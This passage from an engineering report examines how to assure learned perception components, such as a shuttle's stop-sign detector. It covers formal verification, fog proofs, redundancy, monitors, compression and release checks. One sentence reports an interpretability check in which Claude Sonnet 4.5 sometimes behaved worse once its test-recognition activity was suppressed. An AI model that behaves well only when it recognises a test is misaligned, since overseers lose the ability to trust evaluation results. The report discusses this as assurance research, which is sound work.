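| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Suitable advice in a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life, up to 262,000 parameters | Small sensor errors have little effect, and similar claims | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still reports the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
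| Image classifiers, 2.5–3.8 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The National Academies wrote in 2025 that such methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The VGGNet16 result shows that size alone is no longer the obstacle, although it covers only 18 cases, some of which alter a single pixel.

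The traffic-sign networks are much smaller, yet the tool could not prove any of the 45 claims about them. Two of the three networks recognised 95–96% of German test signs. The claims allowed each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, and in 36 cases the tool found a changed image that the network labelled differently. These networks are unusual because their developers restricted most weights to +1 or −1 to save computing power. Even so, the result shows that a network with good test accuracy can still be hard to prove robust.

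Developers can train a network so that proofs succeed more often, but this usually makes it less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a tool could also prove that the label stays correct if no pixel value changes by more than 2 out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, labelled only 57.2% of images correctly, and the proofs succeeded for 35.5%. The shuttle may miss at most one sign in 2,000, so its engineers could not base their argument on proofs that fail for this many images.

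### What a proof about pixels leaves out

The claims about ACAS Xu concern real encounters, because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers can cover every encounter of a certain kind by giving a range for each input. For the stop-sign detector, they would need a formula for "every image that contains a stop sign", which nobody knows how to write.

Most proofs about image networks therefore start from a particular photograph and cover small changes to its pixels. The smallest traffic-sign images in the competition have 2,700 pixel values. If each value may change by at most one, a single proof covers about 10¹²⁸⁸ images that a person could not tell apart. Even if the engineers have proofs for 10,000 photographs, those proofs will almost certainly not cover the next one the shuttle takes. To estimate how often the detector will work in service, the engineers still need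 a representative sample and the statistics of testing.

Such a proof also does not cover new kinds of objects. The image of the stop sign with flashing lights, for example, would differ from the old photographs by much more than a few brightness levels. The National Academies call the changes that these proofs cover "highly restrictive" and conclude that verification has to rely on testing.

Some researchers describe the changes in physical terms instead. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers every image that an indoor camera could take as it moves a tiny distance, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved 93 of 100 claims. But at 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the shuttle moves about 140,000 times as far between frames.

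Another approach is to put a learned image generator in front of the network. In a problem about an aircraft taxiing, the generator produces a camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent other variation. The network steers from that image. A proof can then cover a range of positions, but it applies only to images that the generator can produce. Engineers therefore need evidence that these images resemble real ones, as they do for a simulator.

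### The fog example

Paterson and colleagues show how a proof about fog could support the stop-sign argument. Their tool, DeepCert, adds artificial fog of strength ε to each verification image. It can prove that a classifier's answer stays correct for every ε below some limit. In their illustrative plot, the detector keeps the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5. If real fog in normal operation stays below that level, they write, engineers may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement.

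That "if" needs evidence of its own, because 0.5 is a setting in a formula and not something that a weather station measures. Suppose ε is the share of each pixel's value that comes from the fog instead of the scene. In uniform fog, the light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% is left. For an object at distance *d* in fog with visibility *V*,

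ε = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*).

At 80 metres, where the published requirement begins, ε stays below 0.5 only if visibility is better than about 350 metres. At 39 metres, where the shuttle must begin to brake gently from 50 km/h, visibility must be better than about 170 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the sign comes within the proven range only at 23 metres, which is too late.

The engineers could use weather records to find out how often visibility on the route falls below 350 metres, and suspend the service when it does. They would also have to show that the formula matches real fog closely enough, since real fog can be patchy, scatter light from headlamps and leave droplets on the lens. Each proof still applies to one photograph with added fog, so it covers fog combined with a half-hidden sign only if the photograph already shows such a sign.

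The result also does not achieve Paterson and colleagues' stated aim for the example, which is to show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a highly competent human driver. That would require measuring how well people spot the same signs in the same fog.

### From the model to the program on board

Besides a successful proof, the AMLAS argument requires engineers to justify that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and to show that the mathematical model adequately represents the trained network and its environment.

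The program on board must use the same weights as the model in the proof. Compressing the model to fit the vehicle's computer changes the weights, so developers then need a new proof. The program must also prepare images in the same way as in the proof. The camera pipeline that Paterson and colleagues describe may adjust the light level, remove noise and resize images before the detector receives them. If the proof begins after these steps, a change of one brightness level in the proof may correspond to a different change at the camera.

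Arithmetic is another source of differences, because many verification tools reason about exact numbers while computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add up the same network's numbers in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software version for checking counterexamples, and they accept that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere. Engineers can deal with this by proving that the output stays within its limit by more than the largest possible rounding error, or by using a tool that accounts for rounding.

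The verification tool can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Another tool gave 955, which its developer attributes to a bug in how the tool reported counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the right answer in advance.

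On one set of 200 claims about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the people who built the set had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that reported a proof every time could also have scored 200. Another set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. The competition's organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This would help assessors trust tools whose code few people have read closely, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent.

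### Proofs about the controller and the vehicle together

A network that steers or brakes a vehicle changes its own future inputs. To prove something about the network and vehicle together, a tool starts with a set of possible states, such as ranges of speed and distance. It bounds the commands the network could output, uses the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow, and repeats this for each time step.

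*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on such problems. In one problem, a small network controls the speed of a car travelling at 30 metres a second, about 80 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds from every starting state in the stated ranges.

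The proof depends on those ranges and on how the other car behaves. The car in front brakes at only about 2 metres per second squared, so it is still travelling at about 23 metres per second at the end of the period the proof covers. The proof therefore does not apply to an emergency stop. It also does not account for errors in perception, because the network receives the distance and speeds as exact numbers. Engineers could prove that the shuttle stops in time whenever the detector reports a sign early enough, and test how often the detector does so.

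A second problem shows that a proof of safety can depend heavily on assumptions about people. Nine small networks advise a pilot whose aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tools proved that this requirement holds even if the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration that the advice allows. At 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved that it holds if the pilot always chooses the middle option, but not if the pilot always chooses the least helpful one, for which they found that it fails.

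How a tool models the controller's timing also affects the result. For a network that controls a pendulum, three tools modeled the controller as issuing a command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the requirement holds. The fourth, immrax, modeled it as acting continuously and found a violation.

These networks have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest image classifiers in the other competition. Bounds loosen with every time step much as they do with every layer, so analyzing a five-layer network over 50 steps is comparable to analyzing a network 250 layers deep. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the bounds grew so wide that no tool could prove the requirement for the full range of starting states.

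Some proofs avoid the time limit. Engineers look for a function of the state, similar to energy, that always decreases as the controller acts. Finding one shows that the system settles down and stays settled. In the network competition, two tools proved 68 of the 80 claims of this type about a simplified drone and refuted the other 12. A small trained network had replaced the drone's equations of motion, so engineers would still have to show how closely that network matches a real drone.

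### Explanations and the study of a model's internals

Other methods are meant to show how a network reaches its answers. The most common produce a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. These maps can reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason, like the classifier that used snow to recognise bears.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to study a classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the same source tag in one corner, and the heat maps suggested that the classifier relied on it. The researchers confirmed this by pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

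Heat maps need their own checks because a map can look convincing without reflecting what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. Some methods passed this test, but others produced nearly the same map as before, which resembled an outline of the object. Researchers can also train a network to rely on a planted cue and see whether the method finds it. Passing either test makes a method more credible but does not show that its next map is right.

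This makes heat maps more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the map for the shuttle's detector highlights the white line across the road, the engineers know which cue to test with edited photographs. But if it highlights the sign, they still don't know whether the detector uses the sign's colour, shape or lettering, or how it will respond to other photographs.

Researchers also study the activity inside a network, for example by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from this activity whether a stop sign is present. If an end-to-end shuttle drove past a stop sign, engineers could use a probe to check whether the model had detected it. But a network can contain information that it does not use, so a stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the driving changes. Engineers would have to repeat this work after each retraining.

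Assessors have given such methods a small role. The verification stage of AMLAS calls for test results and, where possible, formal proofs. Its argument has no separate branch for explanations. The National Academies expect interpretability to become more important for learned components, but the verification they describe consists of tests. AI developers have gone somewhat further in assessing their own models. Before releasing its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, to check whether its good behaviour depended on that recognition. In some cases the model behaved worse, which gave Anthropic a reason to trust the ordinary test results a little less.

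## Reducing how much safety depends on the learned component

Tests and proofs cannot show that a stop-sign detector almost never fails, but engineers can still build a safe shuttle around it if other parts of the system catch most of its mistakes. In the earlier calculation, a map that caught 99% of missed signs raised the detector's permitted miss rate from one in 200,000 to one in 2,000. The safety argument then has to show that the other parts still work when the detector fails.

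### A simple channel that takes over

Engineers can run the learned component alongside a conventional program that takes control when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit. This program is simple enough to assure by the usual methods.

On the shuttle's fixed route, engineers can store the position of every stop line. A backup program compares the distance to the next line with the shuttle's speed, and brakes if waiting any longer would leave too little room to stop. At 50 km/h, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 19 metres. A delay of half a second adds 7 metres and a possible error in the shuttle's position adds 2, so the backup must act 28 metres before the line. Normal braking starts at 39 metres, so the backup intervenes only if the shuttle is about 0.8 seconds late to brake.

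On a wet road where the brakes can slow the shuttle at only 3 metres per second squared, the backup would have to act at 41 metres, before normal braking begins. It would then intervene at every stop sign, so the shuttle would have to approach more slowly in the rain.

The argument now needs evidence that the limit is early enough in every permitted condition, that the shuttle measures its speed and position accurately, and that the backup can override the other software whatever that software does. Brake tests, calculations and code reviews can provide most of this. But the backup uses only the stop lines on its map, so it does not help with a temporary sign at roadworks. It also can't prevent the shuttle from braking for a sign that does not exist, because it can only add braking.

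*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It also describes an even simpler safeguard for ordinary lane-keeping assistance, a limiter that blocks any steering too sharp for the driver to correct. The limiter needs no cameras. The driver corrects milder errors, so one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than that. This approach does not work if nobody is watching the road, because even a mild steering error can then take the car out of its lane.

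A backup can also make it safer to collect evidence. Herd and colleagues suggest running a learned component inside a safety envelope, meaning limits that other parts of the system enforce. Engineers can then count the component's mistakes in service while the envelope prevents those mistakes from causing harm.

### Aircraft with a trusted backup

US Air Force F-16s have had a backup of this kind since 2014, although it takes over from the pilot rather than a neural network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft is about to run out of room for the climb, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

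Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a related design. The Boeing 777's flight computers contain a sophisticated controller and a simpler one derived from the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in conditions where the simpler one could keep it stable. This protects against a mistake in the sophisticated controller but not against failure of the computers that run both.

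Darren Cofer and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). In their demonstration, monitors checked a neural network that steered an aircraft on the ground, and the system stayed safe even when the network was defective. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake to a stop, but a flying one needs a backup that can keep it in the air and eventually land it. The safety argument must also show that the backup does not rely on the sensor data that caused the network's error.

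### Two channels with a shared weakness

If no simple channel can do the job, engineers can add a second detector that uses another sensor or model. Suppose each detector misses 0.5% of signs, and the shuttle stops if either one reports a sign. If their errors are independent, the probability that both miss the same sign is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025% (one sign in 40,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a hedge in front of the sign. These shared misses, which engineers call common-cause failures, affect 5% of 0.5%, or 0.025%, of signs. The detectors' other misses coincide by chance on about 0.002% of signs. In total, both detectors miss about 0.027% of signs, or one in 3,700, which is 11 times as many as before.

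The pair still meets the limit of one in 2,000, but would not if the shared portion were 10%. Better detectors may not help much. If developers halved each detector's miss rate without addressing the hedges, the joint miss rate would fall only from 0.027% to 0.026%.

Conventional software has the same problem. *Mitigating potential deviations* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov) reviews experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs helped, but usually much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. One explanation is that the same parts of the task were hard for everyone, so the teams made similar mistakes. The paper recommends using different sensors, training data, models and development tools, and measuring how often the channels fail together.

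### Choosing a voting rule

A system that stops when either detector reports a sign also stops for either detector's false reports. The table assumes that each detector misses 0.5% of signs and falsely reports a sign at 0.5% of junctions without one. In the third column, 5% of each detector's misses are shared by all the detectors.

| The shuttle stops if a sign is reported by | Missed signs, independent errors | Missed signs, 5% shared | False stops, independent errors |
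|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Either of two | 0.0025% | 0.027% | 1.0% |
| Both of two | 1.0% | 0.97% | 0.0025% |
| At least two of three | 0.0075% | 0.032% | 0.0075% |

Engineers often choose two-out-of-three voting because it reduces both kinds of error. With only two channels, there is no majority when they disagree. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a converted golf cart that measured distance with both lidar and a stereo camera. Its engineers gave more weight to the lidar and used the camera as a check, so they needed to know how often the lidar would be wrong when the camera was right.

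Voting also depends on all the sensors working. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a 2018 German paper by Berk, Schubert and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and Audi, points out that a camera may perform poorly at night and a lidar may get dirty. Suppose one of the three detectors is useless 20% of the time, and the shuttle still requires two reports. Even with independent errors, the overall miss rate rises from 0.0075% to about 0.2%. The system has to detect the loss and respond, for example by cleaning the sensor, slowing down or ending the service.

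### Where BMW's factor of 100 comes from

Voting could greatly reduce testing because engineers can test each channel for a modest miss rate and calculate a much lower one for the system. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a camera, a lidar and a radar that make a car brake if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. Adjusted for the limited data, their estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.

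If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃,

which comes to about one in 91,000. Testing the whole system to get the same estimate would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, hence the factor of 100.

This worked example does not measure how much testing BMW saved. Werling and colleagues say they gave up some realism for clarity, especially in the numbers. Besides independence, the example assumes that the encounters represent real use and that nothing else in the system fails. BMW's full method includes a separate analysis of dependence between sensors.

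The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something makes all three sensors miss the pedestrian, such as a parked van blocking their view. The true miss rate is then about ten times the estimate, yet there is a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters will include no such case. Even if the engineers never see two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, they can directly conclude only that such misses happen less than once in about 330 encounters.

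The reduction in testing can look much larger for stricter targets. For a target of one dangerous perception error in a billion hours, Berk and colleagues estimate that testing the whole system would take about 2 billion hours. With two-out-of-three voting and independent errors, they estimate that each sensor would need only about 1,000 hours. If the sensors always failed together, voting would not reduce the testing needed. In their model, a correlation of 0.01 between the sensors' errors would raise the requirement to roughly 90 million hours per sensor.

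### How independent learned models are

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability *p*. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with a probability of about

ρ*p* + *p*².

Researchers trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Changing a network's design or starting weights made almost no difference, but training the two networks on separate images reduced the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. If two stop-sign detectors each missed 0.5% of signs and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss the same 0.3% of signs, so the second detector would catch only 40% of the signs the first one missed.

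These networks were small and only 66% to 91% accurate, so the correlations may not apply to good detectors. They are also weak evidence about a camera paired with radar. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a rough imitation of different sensors, made their errors less correlated but still far from independent. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

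Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation in a system to be low enough for the full saving takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to using several versions of conventional software. Engineers can make better progress by looking for shared causes of failure and testing them deliberately. The shuttle's team could park a van in front of a sign, spray dirty water over all the sensors, or drive into low sun, and see which channels fail together. These tests still miss shared causes that nobody thought of.

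ISO 21448 allows engineers to set separate test targets for redundant channels. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that engineers must first analyse whether the channels are independent and account for any shared failures. This requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals, which a company may not have if it buys a finished sensor with its software.

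### Monitoring conditions and unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and triggers a safe response when a measurement crosses a limit. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Dstl that include separate monitors for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the shuttle, these could check the light level, whether the camera lens is clean, and whether a reported sign keeps appearing and disappearing.

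Some of these monitors can be very simple. A light meter would have shown that the shuttle was running in the dark in December, although it had been tested only in daylight. A visibility sensor could detect fog thicker than the detector's tests or proofs cover. The argument then needs evidence that the instrument is accurate, that its limit matches the tested conditions, and that the shuttle can respond before conditions get worse.

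Detecting an unfamiliar object is much harder. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Jingyang Zhang et al., 2023) compared many methods, using image classifiers trained to recognize a fixed set of categories. One measure was how often a method rated an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. With 1,000 categories, a method called ASH scored about 96% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but only about 78% when they were similar. Newer methods have done somewhat better. The stop sign with flashing lights in the earlier example is one of the harder cases, because it resembles an ordinary stop sign.

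Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the model is about each answer. A model's own confidence score may be high even when its answer is wrong, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance add information about the surroundings. For an automated parking system, they combine uncertainty about the model and its data with current measurements of conditions such as light, rain and fog. They use these to estimate how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is, and they update the estimate as conditions change.

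The monitor can trigger a milder response than an emergency stop. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead and slows down to get a better look. At 30 km/h, the shuttle needs only 14 metres to stop gently, so its camera takes about 79 images of a sign between 80 metres away and the braking point, compared with 30 at 50 km/h. Slowing down does not help if the detector would miss the sign in every image. An argument that relies on slowing down therefore needs evidence that the extra images improve detection in the conditions that trigger the monitor.

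The Safety Critical Systems Club sets the broader objective that the system should tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training data. One way to meet it is to detect such inputs, but engineers could also show that the system stays safe without detecting them. For example, the shuttle would stay safe if the stop-line backup braked at a strange-looking sign that was on its map.

### When the monitor is also learned

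A learned monitor can have the same weaknesses as the component it checks. The National Academies warn that a system may rely on computer vision to decide whether it is still in its operating domain, and that this software makes mistakes too. If engineers train the monitor on the same photographs as the detector, both may fail on the same unfamiliar sign. Adding a second learned monitor to check the first does not solve the problem, because the engineers would still have to show that the second one works on unfamiliar inputs.

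Even choosing between models can introduce errors. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe a small model car that used one network to steer on straights, another for corners, and a third to choose between them. The combination did significantly better than a single network in initial tests, but the third network sometimes chose the wrong one.

Learned limits also need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a learning method to refine the limits of the parking system's operating domain from simulated runs. One resulting rule, for fast driving in rain, includes a fog value. If that value means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the rule permits driving when visibility is below 2,615 metres and forbids it when the air is clearer. A reviewer can spot this mistake because the rule is short enough to read, but it would be much harder to find inside a neural network.

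The best way to avoid circular reasoning is to use a monitor that does not depend on machine learning, such as a light meter or the backup with stored stop lines. If that isn't possible, engineers can at least measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when the detector fails, which matters more than the monitor's overall accuracy. If the detector missed 40 signs in testing and the monitor flagged 30 of those approaches, it caught 75% of the misses. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 87%. If the detector misses one sign in 2,000, collecting 40 misses would take about 80,000 approaches, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of failure that occurred in testing.

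### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one in 250 approaches is of an unfamiliar type, and the monitor flags 90% of these but also 5% of familiar ones. With 240 approaches a day, it raises about 12 false alarms and just under one genuine alarm. If the shuttle waited for a remote operator each time, the service would stop about once an hour, almost always because of a false alarm.

Unnecessary stops can also injure people. Betschinske and colleagues discuss automatic emergency brakes that react to an obstacle that isn't there. Another vehicle may hit the car from behind, or passengers may fall. Engineers can derive a limit on such stops from the tolerable rate of harm, as they did for missed signs.

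Suppose the project will tolerate one injury per million hours from unnecessary hard stops. Another vehicle is close behind in 10% of these stops, it fails to stop in time in 1% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. The chance of injury per stop is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000, so the shuttle may make at most one unnecessary hard stop every 500 hours. If every false alarm caused a hard stop, the shuttle would make about 500 times as many as this limit allows. Standing passengers would make the limit stricter.

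Engineers can raise the monitor's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more unfamiliar inputs. They can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. The shuttle might slow gently when an image looks unusual, and brake hard only when the backup calculates that the shuttle would otherwise cross a stop line too fast. Each response needs its own evidence that it is safe, including how people behind the shuttle react when it slows for no visible reason.

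### Tasks without a simple safe fallback

A simple fallback works best when the system can stop and stay stopped without creating a new danger. BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In Werling and colleagues' example, such a system asks the driver to take over before roadworks, in rain or when the jam clears, and stops in its lane if the driver does not respond. Stopping in a slow queue is much less dangerous than in fast-moving motorway traffic.

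A driverless vehicle on an open motorway may need to reach the hard shoulder as its fallback. It has to find a gap in the traffic and change lanes, which requires much of the perception that may have just failed. Even the slow shuttle cannot safely stop everywhere. If a monitor raises an alarm while the shuttle is on a level crossing, the shuttle has to keep moving, and something must check that the way ahead is clear.

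Other tasks have no simple fallback because only a learned component can extract the necessary information. A conventional obstacle sensor can detect a construction worker beside the road but cannot distinguish a signal to wait from a signal to go. The shuttle can reasonably stop at first, but it may block an ambulance if it stays there, and the only alternative may be a remote operator.

The hypothetical runway-alignment system described earlier would have to keep the aircraft straight just after touchdown, when it is moving too fast to stop at once. Its backup would need another reliable way to find the centre of the runway, or a pilot ready to steer immediately.

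Switching off a system that controls medical treatment can harm the patient. If a model adjusts a sepsis patient's vasopressor, suddenly stopping the drug could make their blood pressure collapse. Keeping the dose at its last setting may also become dangerous as the patient's condition changes. The fallback is therefore a clinician, and the safety argument needs evidence that one will be available, notice the alarm and understand the patient's condition in time to choose the next dose.

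## Checking the argument at release and keeping it true in service

Engineers collect much of their evidence before the finished system exists. They may test the stop-sign detector on a workstation, the backup program on a test track and the brakes at a factory. At release, they have to show that this evidence applies to the shuttle that will carry passengers, and they have to keep checking that it still applies while the shuttle is in service.

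### Logging the assumptions

Deployment is the last of the six AMLAS stages. Paterson and colleagues divide it into four activities. Engineers record the assumptions that safety depends on, check the real hardware and software against them, test the component inside the system, and write the deployment part of the safety argument. They repeat the stage for every update.

The assumptions concern the computer, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive. The shuttle's log should also cover the people who work with the shuttle and the place where it runs.

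| Assumption | Check before release |
|---|---|
| The computer processes ten images a second | Measure the rate on the shuttle, on a hot day, with all its other software running |
| The camera matches the one behind the verification data | Inspect every shuttle and compare photographs of the same sign |
| The onboard software library gives the same answers as the one used in development | Run the same images through both |
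| The shuttle runs only in daylight | Compare the timetable with sunrise and sunset for the whole year |
| The map contains every permanent stop sign | Drive the route and compare |
| A remote operator answers within 30 seconds | Place test calls, including at the busiest hour |

Engineers should check the installation itself rather than rely on another document, because the purchase order may list the right camera even though a garage has since fitted a different one. A mismatch doesn't have to block the release, but someone must show that the system still meets its safety requirements. If the shuttle uses a newer library version, for example, the engineers need tests showing that the change does no harm.

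### Compressing the model to fit the vehicle

In the published stop-sign example, the onboard computer matches the one in the log, but the machine-learning library does not. The developers used TensorFlow, while the small computer in the vehicle needs a lighter version, TensorFlow Lite. Converting the model involves quantisation, which stores its weights less precisely.

Quantisation often reduces each weight from 32 bits to 8, so the model takes up a quarter of the space. Eight bits allow about 255 levels. If the weights in a layer range from −2.54 to 2.54, the levels are 0.02 apart. A weight of 0.013 then becomes 0.02, and a weight of 0.009 becomes 0.

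These errors are small, and many cancel out. If the cut-off is 0.5, a clear sign might score 0.98 before compression and 0.97 afterwards, and the detector would still report it. But a faded sign's score might fall from 0.51 to 0.49, and the compressed detector would miss it.

Paterson and colleagues therefore rerun the verification on the vehicle's own computer, to show that the compressed model still meets the three requirements for missed signs, false reports and position. The engineers should run this verification at normal driving speed. If the computer processes only six images a second, the detector receives 18 images of a sign before the braking point instead of 30, but it must still find the sign in 15 of them. A test that feeds in stored images and waits for each result would not reveal this problem.

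The developers also need to finalize the compression settings before verification, so that they do not use the verification data for development.

### Why the same average accuracy is not enough

Suppose the engineers run the original and compressed detectors on the same 40,000 recorded approaches. Each misses 12 signs, or about one in 3,300, which is within the limit of one in 2,000.

| | Original | Compressed |
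|---|---|---|
| Missed in bright light (36,000 approaches) | 10 | 2 |
| Missed in dull light (4,000 approaches) | 2 | 10 |
| All missed signs | 12 | 12 |
| Missed signs that are also absent from the map | 0 | 4 |

In dull light, the compressed detector misses one sign in 400, five times the limit of one in 2,000. That limit assumes that the map catches 99% of the signs the detector misses, but the map cannot catch four of the 12 signs missed here because they are temporary signs at roadworks. Both safeguards therefore fail on one approach in 10,000, which is 20 times the rate the project can tolerate, one in 200,000.

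The engineers can find the difference by comparing the detectors on each approach. If both miss the same two signs, the compressed detector has ten new misses, few enough for someone to examine each one and look for what they have in common.

### Testing the whole shuttle and limiting exposure

Integration tests check for faults in the connections between parts. For example, some software stores an image's colours in the order red, green, blue, and some in the order blue, green, red. If the camera software stores them in one order and the detector reads them in the other, red signs will appear blue to the detector. It could then pass all its tests on stored images but fail on the road. AMLAS calls for a test plan with expected results and an explanation of why the tests are sufficient.

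The shuttle can then enter service in stages. It might first run in shadow mode while a person drives, then drive itself with an attendant on board, then run without the attendant for a few hours a day, and finally work the full timetable. The engineers should decide beforehand what result would let them move to the next stage.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how three English hospitals introduced a prostate-cancer tool in stages. The tool, Paige Prostate, marks suspicious tissue on scanned biopsy slides and suggests how aggressive a cancer is. Pathologists first worked without it to provide a baseline. They then recorded their own diagnosis before looking at the tool's output, first in a small pilot and then in a full study. After that, they could consult the tool whenever they liked.

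The full study covered 386 patients at two hospitals. After seeing the tool's answer and reviewing disagreements, the pathologists changed the diagnosis or grade for 21 patients (5.4%), and five of these changes could have affected treatment. However, the pathologists' judgements were not fully independent of the tool. One pathologist treated a tiny suspicious area differently from usual because they knew the tool would check it next.

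The third hospital handled only 11 cases in the full study before its staff found the extra data entry too slow and moved on to unrestricted use. Even if none of those cases or the ten from its pilot had a serious problem, 21 cases would show only that such problems affect fewer than about 13% of cases. The hospital could rely only partly on results from the other two, because each hospital had connected the tool to its computer systems differently.

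### Who can stop a release

The person who decides whether a release is safe should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date. In England, a hospital that introduces health software must appoint an experienced clinician as clinical safety officer to oversee the software's safety case. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) reports that before one hospital could use the prostate tool, it had to validate the tool internally and get approval from both the department and the wider hospital organisation.

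For the shuttle, the developer's safety lead and the operating company should each be able to stop the release alone, and both should have to agree before it resumes. The attendant should be able to end any journey without asking. Any of these findings should be enough to stop a release:

- A logged assumption is false, and nobody has shown that the shuttle is safe without it.
- The detector exceeds its limit in any listed condition or at any sign on the route.
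- Results on the road differ from results on recordings, and nobody can explain why.
- The backup or a monitor fails to act when it should.
- Important evidence comes from a different version.

The project should agree on this list before the results arrive. Otherwise, people who want to launch on schedule will have a strong incentive to find harmless explanations for any problems that appear just before release.

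### Tying measurements to claims

Engineers give each safety performance indicator a threshold and attach it to a particular claim in the safety case. The shuttle's punctuality would not qualify as an indicator, because lateness does not contradict any safety claim.

| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports stop signs early enough | Mapped signs that the detector missed | 4 in a week |
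| The shuttle rarely stops hard without reason | Unnecessary hard stops | 2 in a week |
| The shuttle runs only in daylight | Time in service below the lowest light level tested | Any |
| A remote operator answers within 30 seconds | Calls that took longer | Any |

The daylight indicator would have caught the shuttle's winter problem on the first dark afternoon of the season.

The threshold for missed signs follows from the limit of one in 2,000. The shuttle makes 1,680 approaches a week, so a detector exactly at the limit misses 0.84 signs a week on average. If misses are independent, it will miss at least one sign in 57% of weeks, so an alarm after a single miss would usually not indicate a problem. It will miss four or more in only about 1% of weeks. If the true miss rate rises to ten times the limit, the shuttle will reach four misses in 97% of weeks.

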